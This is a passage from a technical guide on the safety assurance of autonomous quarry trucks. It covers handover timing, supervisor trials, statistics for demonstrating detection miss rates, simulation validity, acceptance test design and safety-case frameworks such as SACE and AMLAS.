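| How long from the alert until the truck gives up control? | It keeps control and brakes before the crossing unless cleared |
| From how far away does it detect a crouching person? | 60 metres in clear air, 25 in fog, 20 in glare; no tests in smoke |

If the truck takes 9 seconds to detect the mud, its slowest detection time, and every other step takes as long as before, the handover takes 18 seconds instead of the 13 calculated earlier. Only 16.6 seconds are available, so the truck has to brake by itself. Its detection distance in glare is 20 metres, but when loaded it needs about 21 metres to stop from full speed, including half a second's delay, so it must slow down when the sun is low.

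The agency's letter mentions dust but does not include it in the list of distances, so the quarry would have to add it. If Tesla has no measurements for a condition, it must supply comparable test data. If it has no such data either, it must explain how and why it expects performance in that condition to differ from performance in ideal conditions. The quarry might treat such an explanation as a reason to run a test, but should not accept it as a substitute.

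NHTSA asks separately how far away the system can detect an object and how far away it can classify it. Suppose the quarry truck detects something at 40 metres but classifies it as a person only at 18. If the truck slows for every unknown object, it has 40 metres in which to slow down, but if it slows only for people, it has 18, which is not enough at full speed.

The agency counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before the collision. If it counted only crashes in which FSD was on at the moment of impact, a system could hand over one second before every crash and have none counted against it. The quarry's contract should likewise count any collision or near miss shortly after a handover, whoever was in control by then.

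NHTSA also asks what triggers each alert, what it looks and sounds like, and whether the driver can dismiss it. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency wants Tesla's reasons and any studies of the effect on drivers. Such a change could make the alert less annoying, but drivers could also take seconds longer to notice it. The purchaser should ask its supplier for the same kind of study before accepting a new screen design.

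The agency also asks for Tesla's research on reaction times, including how Tesla recruited its test participants. Recruitment matters because a supplier's engineers already know what each alert means and may respond much faster than a supervisor in her first month. The agency then asks which forms of misuse Tesla considered and what it did about each. At the quarry, an obvious misuse would be clearing every alert without opening the camera view.

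Purchasers can't rely on the regulator to publish the answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of one earlier response, so no public version exists. A purchaser who wants such figures has to require them in the contract.

### What the company should see in a trial

The trial should use the quarry's own supervisors, including new staff and night staff. They should watch as many trucks as they will in normal work, while also answering the radio and keeping the shift log. They should not know when a problem will occur or what it will be. A supervisor who expects a muddy lens in the next five minutes will stare at the camera views, so the trial will measure only her reaction time.

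After the first unexpected problem, people watch for the next one, so the company should record each person's first response separately and spread the other problems over long, uneventful sessions. It can use simulated trucks for most of this, which keeps people off the road and lets it create eight alerts at once. It should then run a few trials with a real truck on a closed road to check that the simulation's radio delays and image quality match the real ones.

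Suppose 12 supervisors each work two four-hour sessions. In one session they see only alerts, and in the other they also see a continuous uncertainty display for every truck. Half start with the display and half without it, so practice does not favour either version. Each session contains five unannounced problems and ten routine radio calls. The results below are illustrative.

| Result | Alerts only | Alerts and uncertainty display |
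|---|---|---|
| Problems handled before the deadline | 54 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Slowest response to an alert | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Radio calls missed | 4 of 120 | 15 of 120 |
| Needless stops ordered | 7 | 16 |

With the display, supervisors respond successfully to only one more problem in 60, which could easily be luck. They also miss more radio calls and order more needless stops. The company would do better to show the uncertainty only for a truck that needs attention, and then test that version.

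In both versions, supervisors missed the deadline in about one case in ten. If the truck brakes by itself when nobody responds, the quarry loses a few minutes with each miss. But if safety depends on the supervisor, that rate is far too high, and the company should not accept the arrangement even if the average response time looks good.

The company should also look at when the late responses occurred. If four of the six late responses without the display came in the last hour of a session, shorter turns at the desk may help more than a new screen. If the late responses came when several trucks needed help at once, each supervisor needs fewer trucks. If supervisors noticed the alert promptly but misunderstood it, the supplier has to rewrite it. The company should then repeat the trial with the new arrangement, because a change that speeds up one step can slow down another.

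## What can tests show, and how much testing is enough?

If the truck fails to detect a fitter in the dust, the supervisor gets no alert, however well she did in her own trial. The company therefore has to measure how often the truck fails to detect people in each situation. No single kind of test measures this safely, realistically and often enough.

### Six kinds of test

| Test | What happens | What it can show | Main weakness |
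|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The software processes stored images and scans | Misses in thousands of past scenes, and whether a new version does better | The truck's braking and steering cannot change the next image |
| Simulation | The software drives a virtual truck | Rare and dangerous events, repeated with one condition changed | Virtual dust, sensors or people may be unrealistic |
| Deliberate sensor faults | Testers cover, unplug or delay a sensor | Whether the truck detects the fault and responds in time | Includes only faults that someone thought of |
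| Closed-site trial | The real truck approaches a dummy on a closed road | The whole chain from sensor to brakes | Slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly |
| Supervised operation | The truck works while someone is ready to stop it | Real work, including events nobody planned | Dangerous events are rare, and interventions hide how they would have ended |
| Shadow mode | The software runs on a truck that a person drives, but controls nothing | Detection in real dust with real people, at no extra risk | Does not show whether the truck would have stopped |

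*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) compares test settings from fully virtual ones to public roads. In more realistic settings, testers have less control over the conditions and find it harder to repeat a result or locate a fault. A supplier can therefore find most faults cheaply in simulation, but the purchaser needs realistic trials before it accepts the truck.

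In supervised operation and shadow mode, someone has to work out afterwards what the right output would have been. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) distinguishes two cases. If nobody intervened, later recordings can show what the right output was. For example, a surveyor hidden by dust at 30 metres may be plainly visible at 10. If someone did intervene, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. The reconstruction may be wrong because it depends on a model of how the vehicle and the people around it would have moved.

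Suppose the supervisor starts braking the loaded truck when it is 25 metres from a surveyor, and the software first reports her at 15 metres. The truck needs 21 metres to stop from full speed, so the company should count this as a miss even though nobody was in danger. The company can identify such misses only if the software keeps recording after the supervisor intervenes.

### The zero-failure rule

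Suppose the company wants evidence that the truck misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the truck would detect a dummy with a probability of 0.999. It would detect n dummies in succession with a probability of 0.999ⁿ, provided that the trials are independent. The company wants a truck this bad to pass no more than 5% of the time, so it needs:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

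It therefore needs 2,995 independent trials without a miss. For any miss rate p and confidence C, the rule is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's miss rate is below p takes roughly 3/p trials without a miss. If a supplier reports 300 such trials, they support a miss rate below about 1%, not zero.

The 95% is the chance that a truck exactly at the limit would fail the test, not the probability that this truck is good enough. A good truck can also fail. One that misses only 1 person in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the company allows, still has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 2,995 trials.

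At ten minutes each, 2,995 trials take about 62 eight-hour days. A quarry company could perhaps run that many for one situation, but not for each of twenty.

### How far would a car have to drive?

The best-known use of this rule concerns road deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so under the rule the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

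Kalra and Paddock called this a lower bound, because real vehicles will sometimes have fatal crashes. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, a few million miles without an injury would be enough. The fleet sizes are out of date, but the arithmetic still applies to any claim about very rare events.

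The calculation uses no knowledge about the vehicle from before the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a Bayesian method that includes such knowledge, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends it. The assessor states only as much prior confidence as the evidence justifies, and the method then uses the least favourable case consistent with that confidence.

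Suppose the supplier designed the quarry truck to miss no more than 1 person in 10,000, and the assessor is 90% confident that it meets this goal, which is odds of 9 to 1. In the least favourable case, the truck either only just meets the goal or only just fails the company's limit of 1 in 1,000. Each trial without a miss is then 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, times as likely if the truck meets the goal as if it fails the limit. After 830 trials without a miss, the odds have risen to 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the company needs about 5,710 such trials to reach 95%, nearly twice as many as the zero-failure rule requires.

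For road deaths, the same method requires 69 million miles of testing if prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. Zhao and colleagues note that less demanding targets, such as those for industrial vehicles on restricted sites, require a feasible amount of testing.

The saving depends on how good the reasons for the 90% are. They could include the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, or a simple emergency-stop function that engineers can verify without machine learning, but not a supplier's faith in its own product. When failures occur, the method can also require far more testing than classical statistics. With 43 deaths during testing, a limit that classical statistics would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate requires 79 billion miles with this method.

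### Why successive images are not independent trials

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 2,995 images of one motionless dummy in five minutes, but together they count as a single trial. Suppose a system has no misses in 3,000 images from 120 separate approaches. This result supports a miss rate below 2.5%, because there were 120 trials. Treating each image as a trial would wrongly lower that limit to 0.1%.

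The results of separate test runs may also share a cause. A hundred runs on one afternoon have the same sun, the same kind of dust and probably the same dummy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that many situations warrant at least some doubt about whether tests are independent.

Salako and Muhammad calculated how much confidence a record without failures justifies under such doubt. They allowed each outcome to depend on the one before and again assumed the least favourable case. As the record grew, confidence in the software first rose and then fell back towards zero, because unreliable software can also be expected to produce a very long run of successes while conditions stay easy. This could be true of the quarry company's second truck, which detected everyone during two calm, damp weeks in May. Another month of damp weather would add thousands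 of detections without showing how the truck performs in dust.

The log also has to record misses and false alarms separately. Salako and Muhammad found that counting every error just as a failure can make the conclusions too optimistic. In one of their calculations, the software makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An analysis that distinguishes the two types of error requires about 10 trillion further correct decisions to restore confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that does not. No truck will ever make that many decisions, but the problem can also affect smaller records. If old logs do not show the type of each error, the assessor can repeat the calculation for every possible split between misses and false alarms and use the worst result.

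### How an average hides the danger

Suppose the truck misses 10 of 10,000 dummies in clear air and 10 of 100 in dust. The pooled miss rate is 20 in 10,100, or about 0.2%, but the rate in dust is 10%, a hundred times the rate in clear air.

The pooled rate depends on how many trials of each kind the testers ran. If a fifth of the encounters at the quarry take place in dust, the rate in actual work will be 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.1%, about ten times the reported figure. A supplier could lower its pooled rate from 0.20% to about 0.15% by running another 10,000 trials in clear air, without changing the truck.

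Separate rates avoid this problem but create another, because some situations will have very few trials. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation and shows how much evidence supports it. For a situation with r detections and s misses, the uncertainty is:

u = W / (r + s + W)

W is a fixed weight, normally 2 when there are two possible outcomes. The belief that the truck detects people is r / (r + s + W). The estimated detection rate is this belief plus a × u, where a is the rate assumed before any tests, for example 0.5.

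If the truck detects 45 of 48 dummies in thick dust by day, the uncertainty u is 2/50 = 0.04, the belief is 45/50 = 0.90, and the estimated detection rate is 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 92%. With 1,998 trials in clear air, u would be 0.001. With no trials at night, u is 1 and the estimate is 50%, which is only an assumption. A low u means only that there have been many trials, so the detection rate can still be very low.

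The method can also use shadow-mode data when the conditions are uncertain. If the visibility meter indicates an 80% chance of thick dust and a 20% chance of light dust, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in thick dust and 0.2 of a miss in light dust.

Herd and colleagues tested the method on a detector for road scenes, using 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection with labels for weather and time of day. The table gives their results for people.

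| Conditions | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled estimate looks very certain, but it gives almost no information about fog. The fog sample has only 22 people, but the weakness in fog is probably real. If the true detection rate in fog were also 65%, five or fewer detections would occur less than once in 10,000 such samples. This calculation assumes that the 22 cases are independent, but some of the people may have been in the same image. Herd and colleagues conclude that the result would justify either keeping the system out of such conditions or collecting more data in them.

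The test counted people in single images, and a miss counted the same whether the person was close and fully visible or far away and mostly hidden. The overall detection rate therefore does not mean that a car with this detector would fail to stop for a third of pedestrians.

When the team combined the results for each situation into one overall estimate, they got the same 65.3% as the pooled estimate, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The uncertainty is larger because there was little data for some situations and doubt about how often each one occurs. The separate rows for each situation are the most useful to a purchaser.

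Estimates for rare situations are sensitive to assumptions and labels. Raising the assumed rate a from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate for fog from 22% to 28%, but barely changed the one for clear days. When the team mislabeled even a small number of clear-day results as fog, it made the estimate for fog look noticeably better. At the quarry, a tester who labels a slightly hazy afternoon "thick dust" would make the truck look safer in thick dust than it is.

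CUBICS also assumes a constant miss rate within each situation and never discounts old results, so thousands of detections by an earlier software version could hide a fault in the new one. It may overlook differences within a situation, such as dark clothing at night. The team tested it on one component, not a whole vehicle.

### When is a simulation realistic enough?

Simulation can supply thousands of trials in rare situations, but they are useful only if the software behaves as it would in the quarry. To check this, the company can stage real approaches and record the positions, visibility and light. The supplier then recreates each one in the simulator. For every pair, the assessor compares what the sensors recorded, when the software detected the dummy and where the truck stopped. These approaches must be new to the supplier, because a simulator tuned to match certain recordings will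 match them even if it is inaccurate in other situations.

Suppose the software detects the dummy in light dust at an average of 31 metres in the simulator but 23 metres on the real road. The loaded truck needs 21 metres to stop from full speed. The average margin is therefore 10 metres in the simulator but only 2 metres on the road, where the truck will not stop in time on some approaches.

Matching averages are not enough either. If the truck misses 4 of 40 dummies both in the simulator and on the road, but not the same 4, the misses may have different causes. An update that fixes the simulated misses might then do nothing for the real ones. In low sun, for example, the simulator may only add a bright patch to the image, while the real camera compensates by darkening the rest of the image, so the truck misses a person standing in the shade.

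If simulated dust or glare turns out to be inaccurate, the company should not count those trials towards the limit on misses. Running more of them would make the measured miss rate more precise but would not correct the error caused by the simulation. The supplier can improve the simulator and repeat the comparison, or the company can use real trials or stop the trucks in those conditions. The simulator may still be good enough for other questions, such as whether the truck brakes correctly once its software has reported a person 12 metres ahead.

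Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart both in a fully virtual environment and on rollers in a laboratory, with printed panels as obstacles. Three problems appeared only in the laboratory:

- The software rarely recognised the picture of a car and often classified the panel as a bed.
- After a single braking command, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely.
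- The lidar, which was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance.

The laboratory setup also introduced errors. The team suspected that the white space around the printed car confused the software, and the distance measurements varied widely after the team scaled the test down to fit the room. A failure in an artificial setting therefore needs investigation before anyone attributes it to the vehicle.

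The virtual environment processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, and the delays varied between runs, so the tests were not repeatable. If a supplier compares two software versions in such a simulator, a difference in their results may come from the simulator rather than the new version. The purchaser should first ask to see the same version run several times.

A mathematical proof of safety may also no longer apply when the vehicle moves to a new place. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) first calculates how safe a system is if its perception errors stay within ranges measured in one environment. It then uses data from the new environment to calculate the probability that the errors there are within those ranges.

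Suppose a safety calculation for the truck assumes that it misses at most 5% of people in light dust. In 50 trials at a new quarry, it misses one. If every miss rate seemed equally likely before the trials, there is about a 73% probability that the assumption holds at that quarry. With three misses, the probability would be only 25%, and the company could hardly rely on the calculation. Peper and colleagues tested their method on an artificial route-following task and a simple simulated car that has to climb a hill, so their results don't show whether it would work on anything like a quarry road.

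### What scenario coverage measures and omits

Suppliers often report scenario coverage, the share of listed scenarios that their tests include. The earlier table of training images has 24 cells, one for each combination of visibility, light, clothing and posture. A supplier that tested 23 of those combinations could report 96% coverage.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as conditions are added, and six conditions with three values each already produce 729. Testers may therefore include every pair of values from different conditions at least once, which takes only about a dozen well-chosen tests. This finds faults that depend on two conditions, such as a camera that fails in low sun on a wet road, but it can miss faults that depend on three or more. Similarly, the supplier's training images include every combination of values for any three of the four conditions, but none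 shows someone in grey overalls crouching in thick dust at night.

A supplier can also weight coverage by how often each situation occurs. If thick dust at night makes up 3% of working hours, the supplier can still claim 97% coverage without testing in those conditions.

These percentages do not show whether the truck passed. A cell may count as covered after one approach to one dummy at one bend. The cells may also leave out the order of events, such as driving from clear air into a dust cloud, which can be harder than driving in steady dust. Above all, coverage is a share of the scenarios that somebody listed, so it does not fall when a scenario is missing from the list, such as the man behind the sheet of plywood. The company should ask for the number of trials and misses in each cell, and how the supplier chose the cells.

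### An acceptance trial for the quarry truck

The company can now design its own trial. In this illustrative plan, it has built the fence beside the haul road and does not run trucks in thick dust at night. It first estimates how often someone will still be in a truck's path in each remaining situation, then sets a limit on misses for each.

| Situation | Encounters per 100 years | Highest acceptable miss rate | Trials needed without a miss |
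|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 50 | 0.5% | 598 |
| Clear, night | 10 | 2% | 149 |
| Light dust, day | 6 | 2% | 149 |
| Light dust, night | 1 | 5% | 59 |
| Thick dust, day, at 15 km/h | 3 | 3% | 99 |

If one miss in ten ends in a collision, a truck exactly at these limits would cause 0.071 collisions per 100 years, or about one every 1,400 years. The company's target is no more than one every 1,000 years, which leaves some margin for situations not in the table. At ten minutes each, the 1,054 trials would take about 22 eight-hour days, spread over a longer period to include different weather.

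Before the trial, the company has to define what counts as a miss. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, argue that common detection scores ignore how much each object matters. Their score accounts for distance, detection time and the likely harm in a collision. An undetected object is critical if the vehicle could come too close to it within the vehicle's braking time plus 10%, which is 4.4 seconds for the loaded truck at full speed.

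For acceptance, the company can use a simpler rule and count a miss whenever the truck does not detect the dummy early enough to stop in front of it. This includes runs in which the truck stops only because it misclassifies the dust as a wall.

Each trial is one complete approach, however many images the truck takes. All the trials in the table use a crouching dummy in grey overalls, since the truck misses people in that posture and clothing most often. A smaller set of trials is used to check that people in other postures and clothing are easier to detect. The dummy also has to resemble a person to both sensors, which the company can check by comparing it with a real person in front of a parked truck.

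The assessor picks the location, direction and time of each run at random and spreads the runs over many days. Some runs have no dummy, because a truck that stops on every run would otherwise pass. These runs and the truck's ordinary work show whether it stays within the limit on needless stops.

The supplier learns the situations and the limits in advance, but not the individual trials. It hands over the software version and settings at the start and cannot change them until testing ends. The company keeps the recordings and holds a second set of trials in reserve.

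**How many misses to allow.** A rule that allows no misses is simple but often fails good trucks. The table shows three plans for a limit of 2%. A truck at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing under each plan, but a truck that misses only 0.5% of people is more likely to pass under the plans with longer trials.

| Misses allowed | Trials | Chance that a truck with a 0.5% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
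| 0 | 149 | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% |

The company has to choose the plan before the first trial. If it plans 149 trials and starts over after each failure, a truck at the 2% limit has a 22% chance of passing within five attempts.

It also needs a rule for declaring trials invalid, for example when the dust settles before the truck arrives. Whoever judges whether a trial is valid should see the visibility readings but not whether the truck detected the dummy. Otherwise, misses are more likely than detections to be declared invalid.

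Every miss needs an investigation, even one the test plan allows. Suppose the truck fails to detect one dummy in 236 trials because the lidar mount vibrates on the rough stretch below the wall. The truck has passed the statistical test, but it will probably miss people on that stretch repeatedly, so the supplier has to fix the mount.

The assessor should also have some days to try to make the truck fail, using plywood sheets, ladders and people lying down. These trials do not count towards the miss rate, because the assessor chose them for their difficulty. If the truck fails to detect a dummy behind the plywood, the company still has to decide how to protect a person in that position.

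If the supplier changes the software after a failure, the old results no longer apply to the truck on offer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same software version. The simplest rule is to repeat the whole trial with the unseen second set, because a change that improves performance in dust may worsen it in clear air.

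Even modest doubt about a supplier's claim that a new version can only be better can cancel the benefit of earlier tests. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many further miles the new version would need in the road-death example if the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs none if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. The last figure is more than the old version needed in the first place.

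The company can save time by first testing the situation in which the truck is most likely to fail. If the truck misses 20% of crouching people in light dust, the first miss will come on about the fifth trial, on average. The company can then send the truck back before spending weeks testing it in clear air.

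## How is the whole body of evidence judged before acceptance?

Suppose the truck passes its trial. The company now has test reports, tables of training images, results for the runtime monitors and records of the supervisors' trial, produced by several firms over more than a year. Even if each document is sound, the truck may still be unsafe at this quarry, because nobody has checked whether the documents together support the decision to use it. The safety case has to show how they support that decision, and the company has to judge whether it succeeds.

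### A safety case for dust

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the truck stops for people in dust". Evidence is a factual record, such as a test log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for Dstl, points out that a claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute directly. Safety case writers therefore divide it into narrower claims until each one can be compared with evidence.

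For the quarry, the main claim might be that a truck running software version 4.2 stops for people on this haul road in dusty conditions as reliably as the company's limits require. The table divides this claim into five narrower ones.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The trucks drive only in dust in which the company has tested them | Someone measures visibility and slows or stops the trucks in time | Shift supervisors' logs, compared with a visibility meter |
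| In light dust, the truck misses at most 2% of people by day and 5% by night | The trials copy the hardest encounters expected on this road | Staged approaches to a crouching dummy |
| In thick dust by day, at 15 km/h, it misses at most 3% | The same, and the truck keeps to the lower speed | Staged approaches and speed records |
| When a dust cloud appears suddenly, the truck slows or stops in time | The monitor's delay and the braking distance together fit within the available distance | Timed episodes of dust |
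| The results apply to the truck as delivered | It has the same software, settings and sensor positions as the truck in the trial | Version records and an inspection |

A reviewer should then ask whether the truck could still hit someone in dust if all five claims were true. It could, because dust also settles on the sensors, and the truck can't detect a thin film of dirt on both camera and lidar. The case therefore needs a sixth claim, that fitters clean the sensors often enough. The evidence could be a test of how far away the truck detects a dummy before and after a dusty shift.

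Many engineers draw safety cases as diagrams, often in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, arguments and evidence. A diagram makes it easier to find claims that have no support. It can also make a weak argument look orderly, so the reviewer has to read the text in the boxes.

### Does the evidence fit the claim?

Suppose the supplier submits a report of 300 approaches in light dust without a miss. The trials tested software version 4.1 at a limestone quarry with pale dust, using walking dummies in visibility of 60 to 100 metres. The company is buying version 4.2 for a quarry with dark dust, and its claim covers crouching people and visibility down to 40 metres.

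The supplier may be able to show that some of these differences are unimportant. If version 4.2 changed only the radio software, a comparison of the files can show that the detection software is identical. A few dozen trials in dark dust, recorded alongside similar ones in pale dust, might show whether the colour matters. But good results at 60 metres' visibility can't show how well the truck detects people when visibility is 40 metres, and trials with walking dummies can't replace trials with crouching ones, so the report supports a narrower claim than the company needs.

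Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing down the extra claim that justifies each such step. The company's own trial also needs such a claim, namely that the dummy resembles a person to both sensors. Once the claim is written down, a reviewer can ask for the measurements.

Arguments borrowed from other projects need the same scrutiny. Safety engineers reuse standard argument structures, which saves work and spreads good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that inappropriate reuse can be dangerous. An argument written for a quarry where nobody walks on the haul road might seem sound here but omit the risk to the surveyors.

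### SACE: the whole system

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is the University of York's guide to safety cases for whole autonomous systems. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the stage on verification. SACE has eight stages: operating context, hazardous scenarios, safe operating concept, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. It covers the work before a system enters service and relies on someone else having already defined "sufficiently safe", so the quarry company has to supply its own limits on how often the system may fail to detect a person.

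SACE describes a hazardous scenario as a combination of what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision it makes. For example, the loaded truck is driving down to the crusher, a dust cloud hides a surveyor, and the truck decides to keep its speed. The same decision would be harmless on an empty, fenced road. A reviewer can check whether the supplier has examined the truck's decisions in this way or only listed parts that might break.

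The main argument has two halves, one for operation within the operating limits and one for operation outside them. A supplier that writes only "not suitable for heavy dust" has left out the second half. The truck, or someone at the site, must recognise when conditions cross the limit, and the truck must stay safe while they do. Hawkins and colleagues want the assessment to cover a system that approaches the limit from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and re-enters. In each case the system may recognise the limit too early, too late, by mistake or not at all, or keep its judgement for too long or too short a time.

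Systems often can't measure the limit itself. SACE gives the example of a car that uses its wipers switching to fast as a substitute for the maximum permitted rainfall, which is acceptable because the wipers switch before the rain gets that heavy. At the quarry, a visibility meter beside the crusher may be a poor guide to visibility at the working face, where the dust is thicker.

If visibility hovers around 40 metres, the trucks may also keep speeding up and slowing down. To prevent this, the company could slow them at 50 metres and keep them slow until visibility has stayed above 50 for ten minutes. SACE says a system should never start driving itself while it is outside its limits. A reviewer can test for this by asking the supervisor to try to restart a truck when visibility is 14 metres and checking that it does not restart.

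SACE requires a test plan that justifies the choice of test cases and the realism of the test site. It also requires a log of who did what and when, which problems occurred and how the testers fixed them. A reviewer should be suspicious if the log of a 22-day trial lists no problems.

### AMLAS: the trained software

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, produces a separate safety case for each machine learning component, and this fits into the case for the whole system. Its six stages form a chain from what the truck must do to the software installed in it. For the quarry, an assessor could follow one requirement along the chain:

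1. The scope is person detection on this haul road, within the truck's operating limits.
2. The truck must stop for a crouching person in light dust, which becomes a requirement to detect that person from at least 21 metres away.
3. The training data include crouching people in light dust.
4. The supplier can explain why it chose this model and how it trained it.
5. Independent people have tested the model on data that the developers had not seen.
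6. The model still meets the requirement once it is installed in the truck.

The last step, which is easy to overlook, is for the assessor to run the same recordings on the supplier's office computer and the truck's own computer and compare the results. If the truck's computer takes 0.3 seconds longer, the truck travels another 2.4 metres before it reacts. A supplier may also simplify a model to fit a smaller computer, which can change its outputs.

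AMLAS mainly deals with software that learns from labelled examples before delivery. If the supplier wants the truck to keep learning at the quarry, this argument won't cover what it learns there.

### The Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives

The club's guide lists the objectives for which a developer has to provide evidence. The current edition is SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), and a contract should cite it. The 2022 edition groups the objectives into three levels: the software and its computer, the design around them, and the whole machine.

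One objective in the 2022 edition reads: "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." To meet it, the system must detect such an input and respond suitably. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests responses such as using the last good value, a constant safe value or a value from another sensor, or declaring the output invalid.

If the truck rejects a dusty scan and uses the last good one, which showed an empty road, it will keep driving as if the road were empty even when a surveyor walks into the dust. For detecting people, a safer response is to treat the hidden part of the road as occupied and slow down. A supplier could satisfy the checklist with either response, so the reviewer has to ask what the truck does when dust hides part of the road.

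Related objectives cover sensor failures, deliberate attacks and wrong outputs. The club expects even the best machine learning software to make errors far more often than conventional safety software, so the design around it has to cope with them. Developers may argue that an objective needs only superficial treatment in their case, and a reviewer with little time should read those arguments first. In 2022 the club acknowledged that its objectives rested more on theory than on practical experience, and it did not yet consider them proven through use.

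### Standards from the car industry

A truck supplier may also cite car industry standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers danger that arises when nothing has broken but some condition exposes a weakness in the design. For example, dust can hide a person from a working lidar. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 21448 for artificial intelligence.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that the two older standards are not enough for highly automated vehicles, and that UL 4600 and ISO 5083 cover what is missing. UL 4600 requires a safety case and sets out what it must address, but lets developers choose how to demonstrate it. A certificate for any of these standards is useful evidence about how the supplier works, but it can't replace a measured miss rate in dust at this quarry.

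### Finding and handling the gaps

Every safety case has assurance deficits, or known gaps. SACE marks the points in its arguments where someone must justify confidence separately. At each point, the reviewer can ask why the claim should be believed, which doubts remain, and why those doubts are too small to matter. If nobody can answer one of these questions, the reviewer has a gap to record.

The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* gives four ways to deal with an assurance deficit: change the design or requirements, restrict operation, gather more information, or accept the risk. The quarry's register might contain an example of each.

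| Gap | Possible result | Action | When to close or review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software may not recognise someone behind a large object | The truck drives into the man with the plywood | Change the requirement: stop for anything more than 40 cm high | After 100 trials with carried objects |
| Nobody has tested the truck in thick dust at night | Unknown miss rate | Restrict operation: no driving | After a full trial in those conditions |
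| Damp dust may stick to the lidar's window | Shorter detection range by the end of a shift | Gather information: measure the range after 20 shifts | When the range stays above 30 metres |
| The trial used only two crouching dummies | People of other builds may be harder to detect | Accept, because 40 extra trials with other dummies found no difference | Each year |

The director who accepts the remaining risk should sign the last row and give the reason, so that readers can later tell whether the company accepted the gap or forgot it.

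Restrictions can end as knowledge grows. The University of York describes this as a way to increase assurance without exposing people to intolerable risk. But a year without an accident in clear air adds no knowledge about how the system performs in dust at night. The register should therefore include the result that would lift a restriction, not just a date.

### Where the doubt comes from

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Simon Burton distinguishes uncertainty in the environment, the system and the safety argument. This distinction helps to decide who should deal with a gap. The quarry can reduce uncertainty in the environment by spraying the road and fencing off the footpath, and the supplier can reduce uncertainty in the system with a better sensor. Neither measure fixes a safety argument based on the wrong trials, because the company still won't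 know how far the measured failure rate differs from the rate in real work.

The account divides confidence in an argument into confidence in its context, its evidence and its reasoning. In the claim about sudden dust clouds, for example, the context may be wrong because clouds at this quarry form faster than anyone assumed. The evidence may be weak because the testers raised every cloud with the same vehicle. The reasoning may fail because the truck misses people mainly in low sun, even if the monitor detects dust perfectly.

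Simplifying the task can remove doubt that more testing can't. In the account's example of software that detects pedestrians, nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. One remedy is to require the software to detect every obstacle, human or not. The quarry's 40-centimetre rule does this, though it causes more stops for boulders.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, are cautious about how much methods have progressed. They expect that a combination of additions to conventional safety assurance may partly close the gaps.

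### Can confidence be a number?

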